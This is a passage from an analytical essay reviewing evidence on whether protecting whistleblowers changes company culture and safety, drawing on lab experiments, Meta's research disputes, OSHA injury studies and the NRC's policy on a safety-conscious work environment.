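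The results support this explanation. The good-faith exception had a significant effect only in industries that patent heavily. Patents per employee rose by about 12%, and the gains appeared about two years after adoption, a plausible delay for research. The results also held without California and Massachusetts, which are home to two well-known technology clusters.

None of this tests whistleblower law. The good-faith exception encourages invention by protecting an inventor's share of the money, which a law that protected only people who report danger would not do. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) explains that the public-policy exception is the one that covers whistleblowers. Its estimated effect on patents was about half that of the good-faith exception and much less robust. For example, it was no longer statistically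 significant when Acharya and colleagues excluded states that had changed their enforcement of non-compete agreements. The public-policy exception also protects people who serve on juries, claim compensation for injuries or refuse to commit perjury, so even a robust effect could not be attributed to whistleblower protection alone.

Stronger job protection may also hurt some companies, which an average gain across all companies can hide. *Penalizing Underdogs* likewise uses the spread of court-made employment protection across US states. It found that companies lagging behind their competitors produced fewer and less influential patents after their states adopted this protection. The decline was mainly in radical innovations, which require a company to reorganise its staff and other resources.

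The claim that protecting whistleblowers improves innovation is therefore still a guess. It is reasonable, since a team that hides failed experiments will probably repeat them, but the best evidence on whistleblower law supports a different mechanism.

### Does protection keep people from leaving?

The claim about retention has more support, again as a claim about climate. Fortune (2022) reported that psychological safety does more than pay to reduce turnover, citing an MIT Sloan study of data on 34 million employees. In that study, a toxic culture was 10.4 times more likely than pay to predict departures. But a culture can be toxic in many ways besides making people afraid to speak. The study's leading predictors of departure also included high levels of innovation, which complicates any promise of both more innovation and better retention.

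Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Psychological safety at work is essential* describes a 2024 study, co-written by Edmondson, that links psychological safety to retention. Castro and colleagues found that teams with more psychological safety were also more stable. In the meta-analysis, it correlated at 0.48 with employees' commitment and 0.53 with their satisfaction, though the correlation with satisfaction was only 0.25 in studies that measured the two at different times. The meta-analysis did not include actual departures, so these correlations are only indirect evidence about retention.

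People probably stay longer where they can speak freely, but that doesn't mean a law against retaliation would keep them. None of these studies compared turnover before and after a change in whistleblower protection. An AI developer that wants to keep its researchers has better reason to train its managers than to rely on a new whistleblowing policy.

### When a warning becomes expensive

The main weakness in the case for leadership is that most of its evidence comes from situations where managers have little to lose by listening. A nurse who admits to giving the wrong dose helps her manager prevent the next mistake, but when an engineer says a product is unsafe, her manager may miss a launch date and lose a bonus. Sometimes the manager is the person she needs to report. Trevor Murray's good standing with his supervisor at UBS did not protect him once he complained of pressure to skew his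 research.

A climate that depends on a particular manager can disappear when that manager leaves or comes under pressure. Edmondson's own findings give some support to this worry, since the 2024 study she co-wrote found that psychological safety is most likely to decline in a crisis, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. An employee who has relied on her manager's goodwill may then have no other protection.

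A legal right does not depend on a manager's goodwill, even if it is slow to enforce and violations are hard to prove in court. Evidence also suggests that law can be more than a fallback. Johnson and colleagues found that workplace injury rates fell by 11–13% after state courts adopted the public-policy exception, though some of that effect may have come from protecting injured workers who claimed compensation.

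## The case that protected disclosure can damage a company's culture

If a law makes employees more willing to report, some of their employers' responses will make the company less open. Employers and sceptical scholars argue that protection attracts complaints from people who want to save their jobs. They also expect managers who fear exposure to share less information and write less down.

### What employers fear

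A law that forbids employers to dismiss whistleblowers gives an employee who expects to lose her job a reason to file a claim. In a 1996 study of New York City's administration, Anechiarico and Jacobs wrote that some poor performers would file claims to keep their jobs for as long as possible, or to harass their supervisors. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) collects such warnings and explains why the law does little to discourage meritless claims. A whistleblower usually needs only a reasonable belief that something is wrong, and she seldom faces a penalty if she is mistaken, because a stricter rule would deter honest people too.

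OSHA dismissed 56% of the 27,921 retaliation cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. A worker can report a real hazard and still fail to prove that her employer punished her for it, so a dismissal doesn't mean that she made things up.

Another worry is that formal reports will replace conversation. An engineer who misreads a test result can ask the colleague who ran the test and clear up the mistake in five minutes. If she fills in an anonymous form instead, an investigator may spend weeks on a misunderstanding. Her colleagues learn that somebody accused them but not who, so they may become guarded with everyone.

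Companies also worry about what their staff write down, because opponents in an American lawsuit can demand internal documents. Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, explained in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) that lawyers routinely warn staff about this. They cited a guide, *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, which warns that an employee who writes "this is negligence" in her notes may give the other side damning evidence. The groups see such advice as a matter of accuracy, since one employee's guess is not the company's conclusion, but if her guess was right, the advice also removes a useful warning.

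Finally, a leaker may take trade secrets along with evidence of wrongdoing. *Meta goes into lockdown* (Heath, 2021) reports that a new member of Facebook's hardware group was amazed to find detailed plans for unannounced products he wasn't working on. A company this open with its staff can lose a lot from a single leak.

### An experiment with false reports

Outside a laboratory, researchers rarely know which reports were false or how much misconduct nobody found. Mechtenberg and colleagues therefore had students at the University of Hamburg play a game for money. In each of 30 rounds, the software put four people together: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. A round went as follows:

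1. The employer chose whether to break a rule, which earned her 50 points and cost the bystander 50 points if the prosecutor uncovered it and 70 if not.
2. The employee saw what she did and could report her to the prosecutor, truthfully or not.
3. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report, and decided whether to investigate. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60 points.
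4. The employer could replace the employee, who then earned nothing instead of 40 points.

About half the employees were low performers, whom the employer would profit from replacing. In one version of the game, the employer could dismiss anybody. In the other, she could not dismiss an employee who had filed a report, even a false one. Each version had 120 participants.

| | No protection | Protection |
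|---|---|---|
| Low performers who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| High performers who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Low performers who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
| High performers who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection helped honest employees, as campaigners expect. Without it, employers dismissed 30% of the high performers who reported, even though replacing them cost money. With it, far more employees reported real misconduct. But false reports by low performers rose even more sharply, prosecutors investigated less often, and a larger share of misconduct went undetected. Protection did not significantly reduce how often employers broke the rule.

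The prosecutors had some reason to be cautious. They lost 20 points for investigating an innocent employer, 10 for investigating a guilty one and 20 for ignoring a guilty one. If *m* is the chance that a reported employer is guilty, investigating loses 10*m* + 20(1 − *m*) points on average and ignoring the report loses 20*m*, so investigating loses fewer points only when *m* is above two-thirds. Without protection, 71% of reports were true, just above that threshold, and with protection only 58% were.

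False reports were only part of the explanation. In another version, employees got protection only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. Low performers then reported innocent employers only 19% of the time, and 76% of all reports were true, a higher share than with no protection. Prosecutors still investigated only 79% of reports. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may trust reports too little when they know the law protects the person who made them. In an earlier draft, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider blamed fraudulent claims more directly.

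Making protection depend on proof would be hard in practice, because proof can take years. Mechtenberg and colleagues give the example of a German geriatric nurse who lost her job after a truthful report. Several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights sided with her.

The results also depended on the job market in the game. When a replacement was no better than a low performer, employers had less reason to dismiss anyone. Protection then roughly doubled the reporting of real misconduct. This time it also deterred some misconduct, with employers of low performers breaking the rule 32% of the time instead of 50%. False reports still rose and investigations still fell.

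Participants in this game could make false accusations without penalty, whereas a real accuser risks her reputation and future jobs, so Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false accusations in practice. The participants were also strangers who changed partners every round, so the experiment can't show how protection affects trust between colleagues. Its most useful finding is that extra reports may not uncover more misconduct if the people who receive them become less willing to investigate.

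Paying whistleblowers could make false reports even more tempting. *Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023) reviews economic theory and finds that rewards strengthen the incentive to expose misconduct but may have unwanted side effects. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which rewards made people significantly more likely to report misconduct and did not substantially weaken their other motives. But as Mechtenberg and colleagues point out, participants could not make false reports, so the experiment did not test whether rewards encourage them.

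*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* notes that false reports have not been a major problem in several American reward programmes. In its economic model, rewards work if courts are accurate enough and the penalties for fraudulent reports are high enough. Where retaliation is severe, whistleblowers need larger rewards, which require higher penalties for fraudulent reports.

### What Facebook changed after Frances Haugen

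Frances Haugen worked in Facebook's Integrity division, which was responsible for making the social network safer. She left in 2021 with thousands of internal documents, including research that showed Instagram could harm young people. The Wall Street Journal and dozens of other outlets based stories on the documents. The company renamed itself Meta that autumn.

Facebook had been unusually open with its staff, and "Be Open" was one of its official values. In October 2021 it made its internal discussion groups on platform safety and election protection private. In the announcement, quoted by The Independent, an engineering director blamed a rise in leaks that were "often taken out of context". Heath, who obtained internal posts, reported that the company listed just over 6,000 people who could join the private safety groups automatically, while everyone else had to apply. Several employees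 pointed out that the restriction would not have stopped Haugen, because she would have been on the list.

The company also tightened its control of research. According to Heath, ten of the 70 talks already approved for an internal research conference had to pass a second, stricter review for the risk of leaks. The company withdrew two talks, including one on how researchers can cope when their employer constantly gets bad press. Senior leaders asked for further reviews of safety research before colleagues could see it, and told some researchers that more managers would have to approve their projects.

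Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive, defended the closed groups in a post to staff. He argued that Facebook had grown too large for everyone to understand everything they stumbled across, and that people would write more freely for colleagues who shared their context. The alternative, he wrote, was that "everything is open but nobody is talking". Most of the staff comments Heath read opposed closing the safety groups. One senior engineer warned that isolating these discussions would make it harder to build safe products, and another predicted more leaks from disillusioned colleagues.

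The timing of the change and the engineering director's explanation make it clear that leaks were a major cause, though not the only one. Meta's staff had grown from 17,000 to over 68,000 in five years, and the company said it had been reconsidering how it shared information since earlier that year.

Some at Meta also seem to want staff to believe that leaking is counterproductive. In a 2026 letter to the company, Senator Chuck Grassley quoted a recorded Q&A in which the speaker said that people expect a leak to create pressure for change, but "the opposite is more likely." If employees believe this, they lose one of the main reasons to report, the hope of achieving something.

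### What researchers told Congress

In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers accused the company of suppressing safety research. A letter from senators, published by Senator Blackburn's office (2025), described internal documents about a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review before anyone could study subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. Meta agrees that it changed its research process after Haugen's disclosures, but Meta and its accusers disagree about why it made the changes and what effect they had.

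Two of the researchers testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) said that Meta assigned a lawyer to scrutinise everything she did when she led research on young people's safety in virtual reality. She said the company told her not to investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing, and that she felt pressing the matter would put her job at risk. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) said lawyers reviewed research at every stage, softened or removed findings, and had recordings and notes destroyed. In written answers to senators, Sattizahn (2025) added that lawyers had edited the results of nearly every report he published at Meta after the Haugen disclosures.

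Meta told the Washington Post that the allegations relied on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". It said that lawyers gave advice but never edited results, and that research leaders decided which studies to pursue. It also said it had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) replied that some approved studies never took place, and that nobody can tell from the number of studies which questions researchers could ask.

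The most serious allegation came from Sattizahn, who testified that Meta demanded he erase evidence, gathered during research in Germany, of adults' sexual demands on children in virtual reality. Meta neither confirmed nor directly disputed the events, but said any such deletion would have been meant to comply with privacy laws on data from children under 13. Savage objected that those laws did not apply, because the researchers were interviewing the child's mother, who had consented.

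Lawsuits have since produced written evidence from the time. Judge Yvonne Williams's October 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, covers four documents from 2022 and 2023 in which Meta researchers discussed legal advice. Two describe lawyers advising researchers to remove findings that showed Meta knew about teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators could use those findings. A third describes lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health.

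Judge Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought this advice to obscure its liability, so the company could not keep the documents confidential. She did not decide whether Meta had committed fraud or misconduct. Meta disagreed and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

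Two California courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and let Meta keep them confidential. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, whose brief supported Meta, the federal court found that the versions from before and after the legal advice still existed. In July 2026 an appeals court in the District of Columbia declined to overturn Judge Williams's order, holding that she had made no "clear and indisputable error", as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) put it.

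There is therefore good evidence that Meta closed internal groups and added reviews, and that its lawyers advised researchers to remove findings. The claim that it destroyed evidence rests mainly on testimony. It is also unclear how much of the lawyers' caution came from Haugen's leak, because by the time of the four documents Meta was facing many lawsuits over teenagers' mental health, which would have made its lawyers cautious anyway.

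Meta's experience supports the sceptics' claim that disclosure can make a company more secretive, but Meta was responding to a leak, not to a new protection law. The disclosures may also have done some good inside the company. Savage, one of Meta's harshest critics, said that Instagram made educating parents a priority only after Haugen came forward.

### When secrecy is cheaper than repair

In the example of the ten employees, where the repair cost $2 million and the penalty was $20 million, the law made repair the cheapest choice as long as all ten knew about the hazard. If each person who knows has a 3% chance of reporting it, and the company can restrict the information to three people, the chance of a report falls from 26.3% to 8.7%. Whether repair is still the cheapest choice then depends on how much secrecy costs the company.

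| The company's choice | Expected cost at 1% each | Expected cost at 3% each |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the hazard | $2.00 million | $2.00 million |
| Leave it, and ten people know | $1.91 million | $5.25 million |
| Leave it, and three people know | $0.59 million + cost of secrecy | $1.75 million + cost of secrecy |

Secrecy is costly because people who don't know about a problem can't help solve it. When the chance is 3% each, secrecy is cheaper than repair only if it costs less than about $250,000. A company that could keep the secret for that little would already have done so when the chance was 1%. So for this hazard, the law doesn't change a company that is already secretive, but it doesn't make an open company secretive either.

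The sceptics have a better case when repairs are expensive. If the repair costs $10 million, the company will leave the hazard alone with or without the law. But with the law, it would pay up to $3.5 million to cut the number of people who know about the hazard from ten to three, compared with $1.3 million without it. If secrecy costs $2 million, the company will let all ten people know without the law, but only three with it. The law then reduces the chance of a report from 9.6% to 8.7%, and seven people who might have helped no longer know about the hazard.

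Secrecy may also make the three who remain afraid to report. As Mechtenberg and colleagues note, anonymity offers limited protection when few people know about the misconduct, because the employer can guess who reported it. If each of the three is only 1% likely to report, secrecy is cheaper than the $2 million repair even if keeping the secret costs up to $1.4 million. But secrecy can also make people angry and more likely to report, as the Meta engineer predicted. If each person's chance of reporting rises from 3% to 3.5%, the repair is cheaper even when secrecy costs nothing.

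### What would make secrecy harder

One remedy is to require companies to share safety findings with a wide internal group. In the example, the $2 million repair becomes worthwhile if just one more person, a fourth, knows. Meta's closed groups were still very open by this standard, since more than 6,000 people could join them. Isolating sensitive research, as Sattizahn described, would be much closer to cutting the group from ten people to three.

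Record-keeping duties help even if every employee keeps quiet, because a court or regulator may find the records years later. However, a duty to keep documents gives managers a reason not to create them. The rule therefore needs to specify what staff must write down, such as the results of safety tests, and how long the company must keep it.

Outside inspectors can find a hazard even if few employees know about it. In the three-person example, a 1.4% chance that an inspector would find the hazard is enough to make the $2 million repair cheaper than secrecy. For a $4 million repair, the chance would have to be about 12%. Inspections that don't depend on reports can also protect whistleblowers, because the employer can't assume that an inspector's visit means somebody talked.

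A company can get around access rules and record-keeping duties by never looking for the hazard. Savage said that Meta would have to remove the under-age children using its headsets if it acknowledged them, and that it deliberately avoided collecting the data. If nobody does the research, there are no findings to share or keep, and employees have no evidence to report. The remedy is to require the company to do the research, or to give outsiders enough access to do it themselves.

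## What happens to reporting and harm when retaliation becomes harder

When a new law makes employees more willing to speak up, a company can fix its hazards or hide them better. Counting serious workplace accidents is a good way to find out which response is more common, because they are hard to hide. In the period that economists have studied most closely, American employers had to tell OSHA whenever an accident killed a worker or hospitalized three or more, and OSHA then had to inspect the site. Researchers can therefore count these accidents without relying on whistleblowers.

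Most of the better studies use difference-in-differences, the method that Acharya and colleagues applied to patents. They estimate a law's effect by taking the change in injuries in states that adopted it and subtracting the change in states that did not. This works as long as the two groups would have followed similar trends without the law.

### When courts restricted retaliatory firing

Dorothy Frampton lost her job at an Indiana gas company after she claimed workers' compensation. In 1973 a court let her sue for punitive as well as compensatory damages, even though she was an at-will employee. In 1981 an Illinois court extended this protection, known as the public-policy exception, to Ray Palmateer, who said his employer had fired him for giving the police information about another employee. Some states did not adopt the exception. In 1991 an Alabama court refused to create one for a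 worker whose employer had fired him after he reported hazards to OSHA.

One state had the exception in 1970, 15 had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. Johnson and colleagues used this gradual spread to estimate the exception's effect on injuries in a 2024 *Review of Economics and Statistics* paper. The timing was close to accidental, because judges could adopt the exception only when a suitable case reached them. Earlier research found that neither a state's economy nor its politics predicted the timing.

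In its simplest form, their model is

ln *y* = *β* × *law* + state effect + year effect

Here *y* is the number of serious accidents per thousand workers, and *law* is 0 before a state adopts the exception and 1 afterwards. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as an unusually dangerous mix of industries, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected the whole country. The estimate of *β* was −0.137. Since *e*^−0.137 is about 0.872, serious accidents fell by 12.8%. Versions of the model that allowed for other laws, regional shocks and separate trends in each state gave falls of 9% to 12%, though the estimate from the most demanding version narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

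The National Safety Council's separate counts of deaths at work, which cover different years and a different mix of states, gave almost the same result. Before adoption, accident rates in the adopting states had not been diverging from those in other states. They dropped mainly in the year after adoption and stayed lower for at least five years. Deaths from accidents outside work did not fall. The researchers also assigned adoption dates to states at random 10,000 times, and only 106 of those assignments produced an apparent effect as large as the one found with the real dates.

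The national rate of fatal injuries at work fell by 41% between 1980 and 1994, from 7.5 to 4.4 per 100,000 workers. Over the same period, the share of workers in states with the exception rose by 45 percentage points. If the exception cut deaths by about 12.4% wherever it applied, it lowered the national rate by about 5.6% (0.45 × 12.4%), or roughly 14% of the total decline.

Some direct evidence also suggests that employers removed hazards. OSHA plans many of its inspections by industry or type of hazard, without waiting for a complaint or an accident, and its inspectors score each violation by how likely it is to hurt someone and how badly. Outside construction, these scores fell by 13.5% after states adopted the exception, according to the most demanding model. In simpler models, the fall was smaller and could have been due to chance. The accident figures are more convincing, because a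 company that had only become more secretive would have kept injuring people at the same rate.

### How much of the credit belongs to whistleblowing

Protecting workers who claim compensation could make employers more careful, just as protecting workers who report hazards could. Most employers pay insurance premiums that rise with their workers' claims, but research suggests that up to half of eligible injuries never lead to a claim. If the exception led more injured workers to claim, each injury became more expensive for the employer, even if nobody blew the whistle. Fifteen states had the exception before Palmateer's case, so any early gains in those states probably came from protecting claims.

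State laws offer a rough way to separate the two, because states passed a different kind of statute for each. Thirty-five states forbade employers to dismiss whistleblowers, and 35 forbade them to dismiss people for claiming compensation. In the simplest model, serious accidents fell by 8.3% after states passed a whistleblower statute and did not detectably change after they passed a claims statute. This suggests that reports mattered. But the claims statutes usually carried weaker penalties, and some states listed no remedy at all, which may be why these statutes had no detectable effect.

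The result for whistleblower statutes is also less robust than the result for the courts. It is not statistically significant in one of the stricter models, and the effect on recorded deaths is not significant in any model. Legislatures choose when to pass these statutes, and may do so as part of a wider push for safety or in response to an unusually bad few years. In the simplest model, OSHA's planned inspections became less frequent after states passed whistleblower statutes. A ban on retaliation should not have caused that, so something else may have been changing in those states at the same time.

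Nobody can therefore say how much of the 11–13% came from whistleblowing. The study is good evidence that protecting workers from retaliation makes workplaces safer, but weaker evidence that hazard reports were the main reason.

### Statutes with and without punitive damages

Roughly half of the states with a whistleblower statute let a dismissed worker recover only her job and her lost pay. An employer that retaliates under such a law risks little more than the wages it would have paid anyway. Only Montana and New Jersey allowed punitive damages, which the court-made exception allowed wherever it applied. Johnson and colleagues compared statutes of both kinds, using the simplest model:

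| Statute | Change in serious accidents without punitive damages | Change with punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Protects whistleblowers | −7.8% | −13.2% |
| Protects workers' compensation claims | No detectable change | −7.9% |

Both rows fit the idea that a law deters retaliation only to the extent that breaking it is expensive. However, the 13.2% figure rests on two states, which is rather few. When the researchers added regional shocks and state trends, whistleblower statutes without punitive damages appeared to work better than those with them, reversing the original pattern. They warned against reading much into that reversal because two states are too few for such a demanding model.

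This evidence suggests that large penalties make a statute more reliable. The paper's abstract goes further, stating that statutes improved safety only when the penalties were strong enough. That fairly describes the claims statutes, but whistleblower statutes without punitive damages were also followed by a statistically significant fall in accidents.

Federal workplace safety law has an especially weak ban on retaliation. An employer that breaks it pays no fine, and a worker has only 30 days to file a complaint. In a 1990 government survey, fewer than 10% of OSHA inspectors said that workers could definitely use their right to complain without fear of retaliation.

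Newer research on a related kind of law also suggests that the law's strength matters. Some companies sue their critics mainly to burden them with legal costs, and many states have passed "anti-SLAPP" statutes that make such lawsuits easier to dismiss. *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work* (Bozos, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared injuries at the same company's sites in different states. Injuries fell at sites in states that adopted these statutes, relative to the company's other sites, and fell further where the statutes were stronger. *Silencing Pollution* (Chen, Ke and Kuang, 2026) found that the same laws reduced companies' toxic emissions without curbing economic activity. Because anti-SLAPP statutes also protect neighbours, journalists and campaigners, neither study can isolate the effect of employees speaking up.

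Even with a ban on retaliation, someone else still has to make the hazard expensive for the employer. In workplace safety, insurers charged employers more after a claim and OSHA could fine them for violations. The exception made it safer for workers to file claims and report violations, which could lead to those costs.

### Why unions made the law more effective

A legal right does little for workers who have never heard of it or cannot afford to use it. Unions explain the rules to their members, help them file claims and complaints, and share the effort among the many people who would benefit.

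Johnson and colleagues found that serious accidents fell by about 20% at unionised workplaces after states adopted the exception. At other workplaces, the estimated fall was about 12% in the simplest model, a result that could have been due to chance, and close to zero in the most demanding one. The exception had no detectable benefit in the 16 states that by 1979 had "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay dues. In the other states, accidents fell by about 20%.

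Union contracts often forbid dismissal without "just cause", but lawyers at the time disagreed about what that meant, and the exception gave unions one definite rule to enforce. The opposite result would have been just as easy to explain, because those contracts might have made the exception redundant. Right-to-work states also tend to favour employers in other ways, so the comparison between states does not prove that unions made the difference. The comparison between workplaces is better evidence, and its results agree with the comparison between states. Union membership has fallen greatly since the 1980s, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that fewer workers may now be able to use the exception.

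### When losing a job costs less

These results concern accidents and violations, so they do not show whether workers complained more. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses changes in unemployment benefits to study complaints. Employers can still fire whistleblowers when benefits are higher, but being fired does less financial harm. When benefits rose, employees complained more about safety, and inspectors found more violations and imposed more penalties.

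The increase in violations and penalties suggests that fear of losing a job had been holding back valid complaints. Sceptics worry that protection encourages meritless reports, and in the Hamburg experiment it did lead low performers to make far more false accusations. But if most of the extra safety complaints had been meritless, inspectors would have found little. Inspectors also find more violations when they inspect more often, so the increase shows that more hazards came to light but doesn't show that workplaces had fewer of them.

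Complaints are valuable to OSHA because it can inspect only a small share of workplaces. In 2016 it inspected fewer than 1% of the eight million it regulated, and between 2006 and 2016 complaints prompted 19% of its inspections. *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) found that complaints were generally more common in industries and counties that had had more serious accidents the year before. According to a university profile of Duke University's Matthew Johnson, a study of randomly allocated OSHA inspections found that each one reduced serious injuries by an average of 9%.

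### When complaining became more dangerous

In July 2005, immigration agents pretending to be OSHA officials told construction workers at an air force base in Goldsboro, North Carolina, to attend a compulsory safety meeting. When the workers arrived, the agents arrested those who were in the country illegally. Complaints to OSHA then dropped sharply at North Carolina workplaces with many Hispanic workers and barely changed at those with few.

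Grittner and Johnson used a much larger change in immigration enforcement to test the reverse. Under a federal programme called Secure Communities, the government checked the fingerprints of people arrested by local police against immigration records and began deportation proceedings against some of them. The programme started in a few counties in 2008 and covered the whole country by January 2013. It had nothing to do with workplace safety, but it gave many Hispanic workers a new reason to avoid officials of any kind. Even those who were citizens might worry about a relative or friend.

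The study covered agriculture, construction and manufacturing from 2003 to 2016. It compared counties before and after they joined the programme, and it compared industries within those counties that employed many Hispanic workers with those that employed few. One set of estimates used every local industry with at least 96 workers, and another used only those with at least 500, for which the survey data on who worked there were more accurate.

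| Comparison | Minimum size | Complaints | Serious accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely Hispanic workforce against none | 96 workers | −18% | +16% |
| Entirely Hispanic workforce against none | 500 workers | −32% | +30% |
| Top fifth by Hispanic share against the rest | 96 workers | −9% | +4% |
| Top fifth by Hispanic share against the rest | 500 workers | −14% | +7% |

The larger numbers are extrapolations, because no local industry had an entirely Hispanic workforce. In the fifth of local industries with the highest Hispanic share, about a third of workers were Hispanic on average, so the lower half of the table is closer to what happened in real workplaces.

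All these figures are also relative to the other workplaces, where serious accidents fell by 5–7% after the programme began, perhaps because it reduced employment in riskier jobs. Serious accidents hardly changed in the top fifth, so the 4–7% in the table reflects a decline that workers there missed rather than a rise from one year to the next.

Still, complaints and accidents moved in opposite directions, which is hard to explain if complaints have no effect on safety. Inspectors also found more violations where more of the workforce was Hispanic, and both effects disappeared at unionised workplaces, where a union can complain on a worker's behalf without naming her. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (Grittner and Johnson, 2021), a later version of the paper, concluded that the best explanation for the results was that employers cut back on safety because they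 expected fewer complaints. This is the reverse of the example of the ten employees, since a repair that used to pay for itself no longer does when each employee becomes less likely to report the hazard.

Fear of deportation may have raised accidents in other ways. A frightened worker may be slower to refuse a dangerous task or to claim compensation, and unions help with both. The government started the programme in counties near the Mexican border with large Hispanic populations, although the researchers allowed for lasting differences between places. Deportation is also a much worse prospect than dismissal, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of what an ordinary threat of retaliation would do.

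The study also found that, even before taking the programme into account, local industries with a larger share of Hispanic workers had more serious accidents but fewer complaints. A regulator that sent inspectors wherever people complained most would have neglected some of the more dangerous workplaces.

### Reporting systems inside companies

All of this evidence concerns lawsuits, regulators and public criticism. The evidence on companies' own reporting systems, which AIWI's campaign is mainly about, is weaker. Stubben and Welch found only a correlation between hotline reports and fewer fines, and few of those reports concerned workplace safety. In their 2018 summary, they reported no link between the number of internal reports and the number of outside ones. Trade summaries of the research still claim that internal reporting reduces outside reports, a claim that benefits companies selling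 hotlines.

*Corporate whistleblower system and workplace safety performance* (Liu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) examines deaths at 266 listed Chinese companies in dangerous industries, including coal mining, chemicals and construction, from 2013 to 2024. It scores each company by how often its published reports used words connected with whistleblowing. The paper reports that an increase of one standard deviation in the score, roughly the typical distance from the average, was associated with a 33.2% reduction in deaths.

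The researchers analysed the natural logarithm of the number of deaths plus one, a common way to stop a few disasters from dominating the results, so the estimated reduction of a third does not mean that a third fewer people died. On the logarithmic scale, the reduction was 0.064 × 1.431, or 0.092, which is 33.2% of the average of 0.276. A reduction of 0.092 multiplies deaths plus one by *e*^−0.092, or about 0.912. For a company with one death, this means a fall to 0.82, or 18%, and for a company with ten deaths it means a fall to about nine, or 10%. A different model in the paper, designed for counts, implies a reduction in deaths of about 23%, assuming that the researchers applied it to the actual number of deaths.

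The keyword score is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. It measures how much a company writes about whistleblowing, and a company can write at length about a hotline that nobody trusts. Of the study's 3,086 annual records, 1,860 belonged to companies that the researchers classed as never having adopted a whistleblowing system. Yet half of all the records scored 1.6 or more on a scale that starts at zero, so at least 300 of those scores must have gone to companies without a system.

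Liu and colleagues proposed that reporting systems save lives by getting companies to spend more on safety and improve their internal controls. They found statistically significant signs of both, but safety spending accounted for only 0.0011 (1.7%) of the 0.064 association with the number of deaths, and internal controls for only 0.0018 (2.8%). Something else must explain the other 95% or so. One candidate is a new management team that takes safety more seriously and also writes more about its hotline. The study compared each company with itself over time, which rules out lasting differences between companies as the explanation, but not a change in management.

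The researchers acknowledge that their results are correlational and that safety culture could explain them. They suggest studying what happens when a regulator forces companies to adopt a reporting system. If the regulator forced some companies to adopt one before others, researchers could compare deaths in the two groups, much as Johnson and colleagues compared states.

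## Nuclear power: regulating whether workers feel free to raise concerns

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. It punishes companies that retaliate against whistleblowers. It also tries to find out whether workers at each plant feel free to raise concerns, and presses the owner to act if they don't. If any regulator can create an open culture, the NRC should be able to, because it keeps at least two inspectors at every operating plant and can refuse to let a shut-down reactor restart.

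### From banning retaliation to expecting openness

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act forbids nuclear employers from punishing workers who raise safety concerns. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, explained in 1997 that the Labor Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both help protect these workers. The Labor Department handles the worker's own claim and can order her employer to reinstate her with back pay. The NRC enforces a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.7, which forbids the same conduct and lets the agency fine the company or act against its licence.

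Even when a worker wins her case, her colleagues may still be afraid to raise concerns. In 1993 the NRC reassessed how it protected people who brought it concerns, and its staff recommended a policy that would make companies and their contractors responsible for the working environment. In the resulting policy, *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996), the NRC expects every plant to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", which it defines as one where employees feel free to take safety concerns to their managers and to the NRC without fear of retaliation. The policy also addresses the fear that speaking up is pointless. According to the trade magazine ISHN's *Defining a safety conscious work environment*, it calls for managers to review concerns promptly, rank them by their importance for safety and tell the person who raised them what happened.

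The NRC expects all this of companies but attaches no penalty to it. It later considered standard indicators of a worsening environment and remedies that it could impose, possibly through a binding rule. But in its 2005 guidance on workers' freedom to raise concerns, it told companies that "no specific action or written response is required". Its 2011 policy on safety culture, which more broadly concerns how much weight safety gets against other goals, is no stricter. In *NRC and Safety Culture*, a post on the blog of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, Lochbaum (2014) complained that the NRC had declared a positive safety culture important without requiring anyone to have one.

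Companies have nevertheless built much of what the policy describes. An employee concerns programme lets workers report outside their chain of managers, and every nuclear plant has one, according to an executive quoted in The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021). If the NRC concludes that workers are afraid to use such channels, it can send the owner a public "chilling effect letter" that asks for a plan to fix the problem. The letter carries no fine, but the NRC controls the owner's licence.

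### How inspectors look for fear

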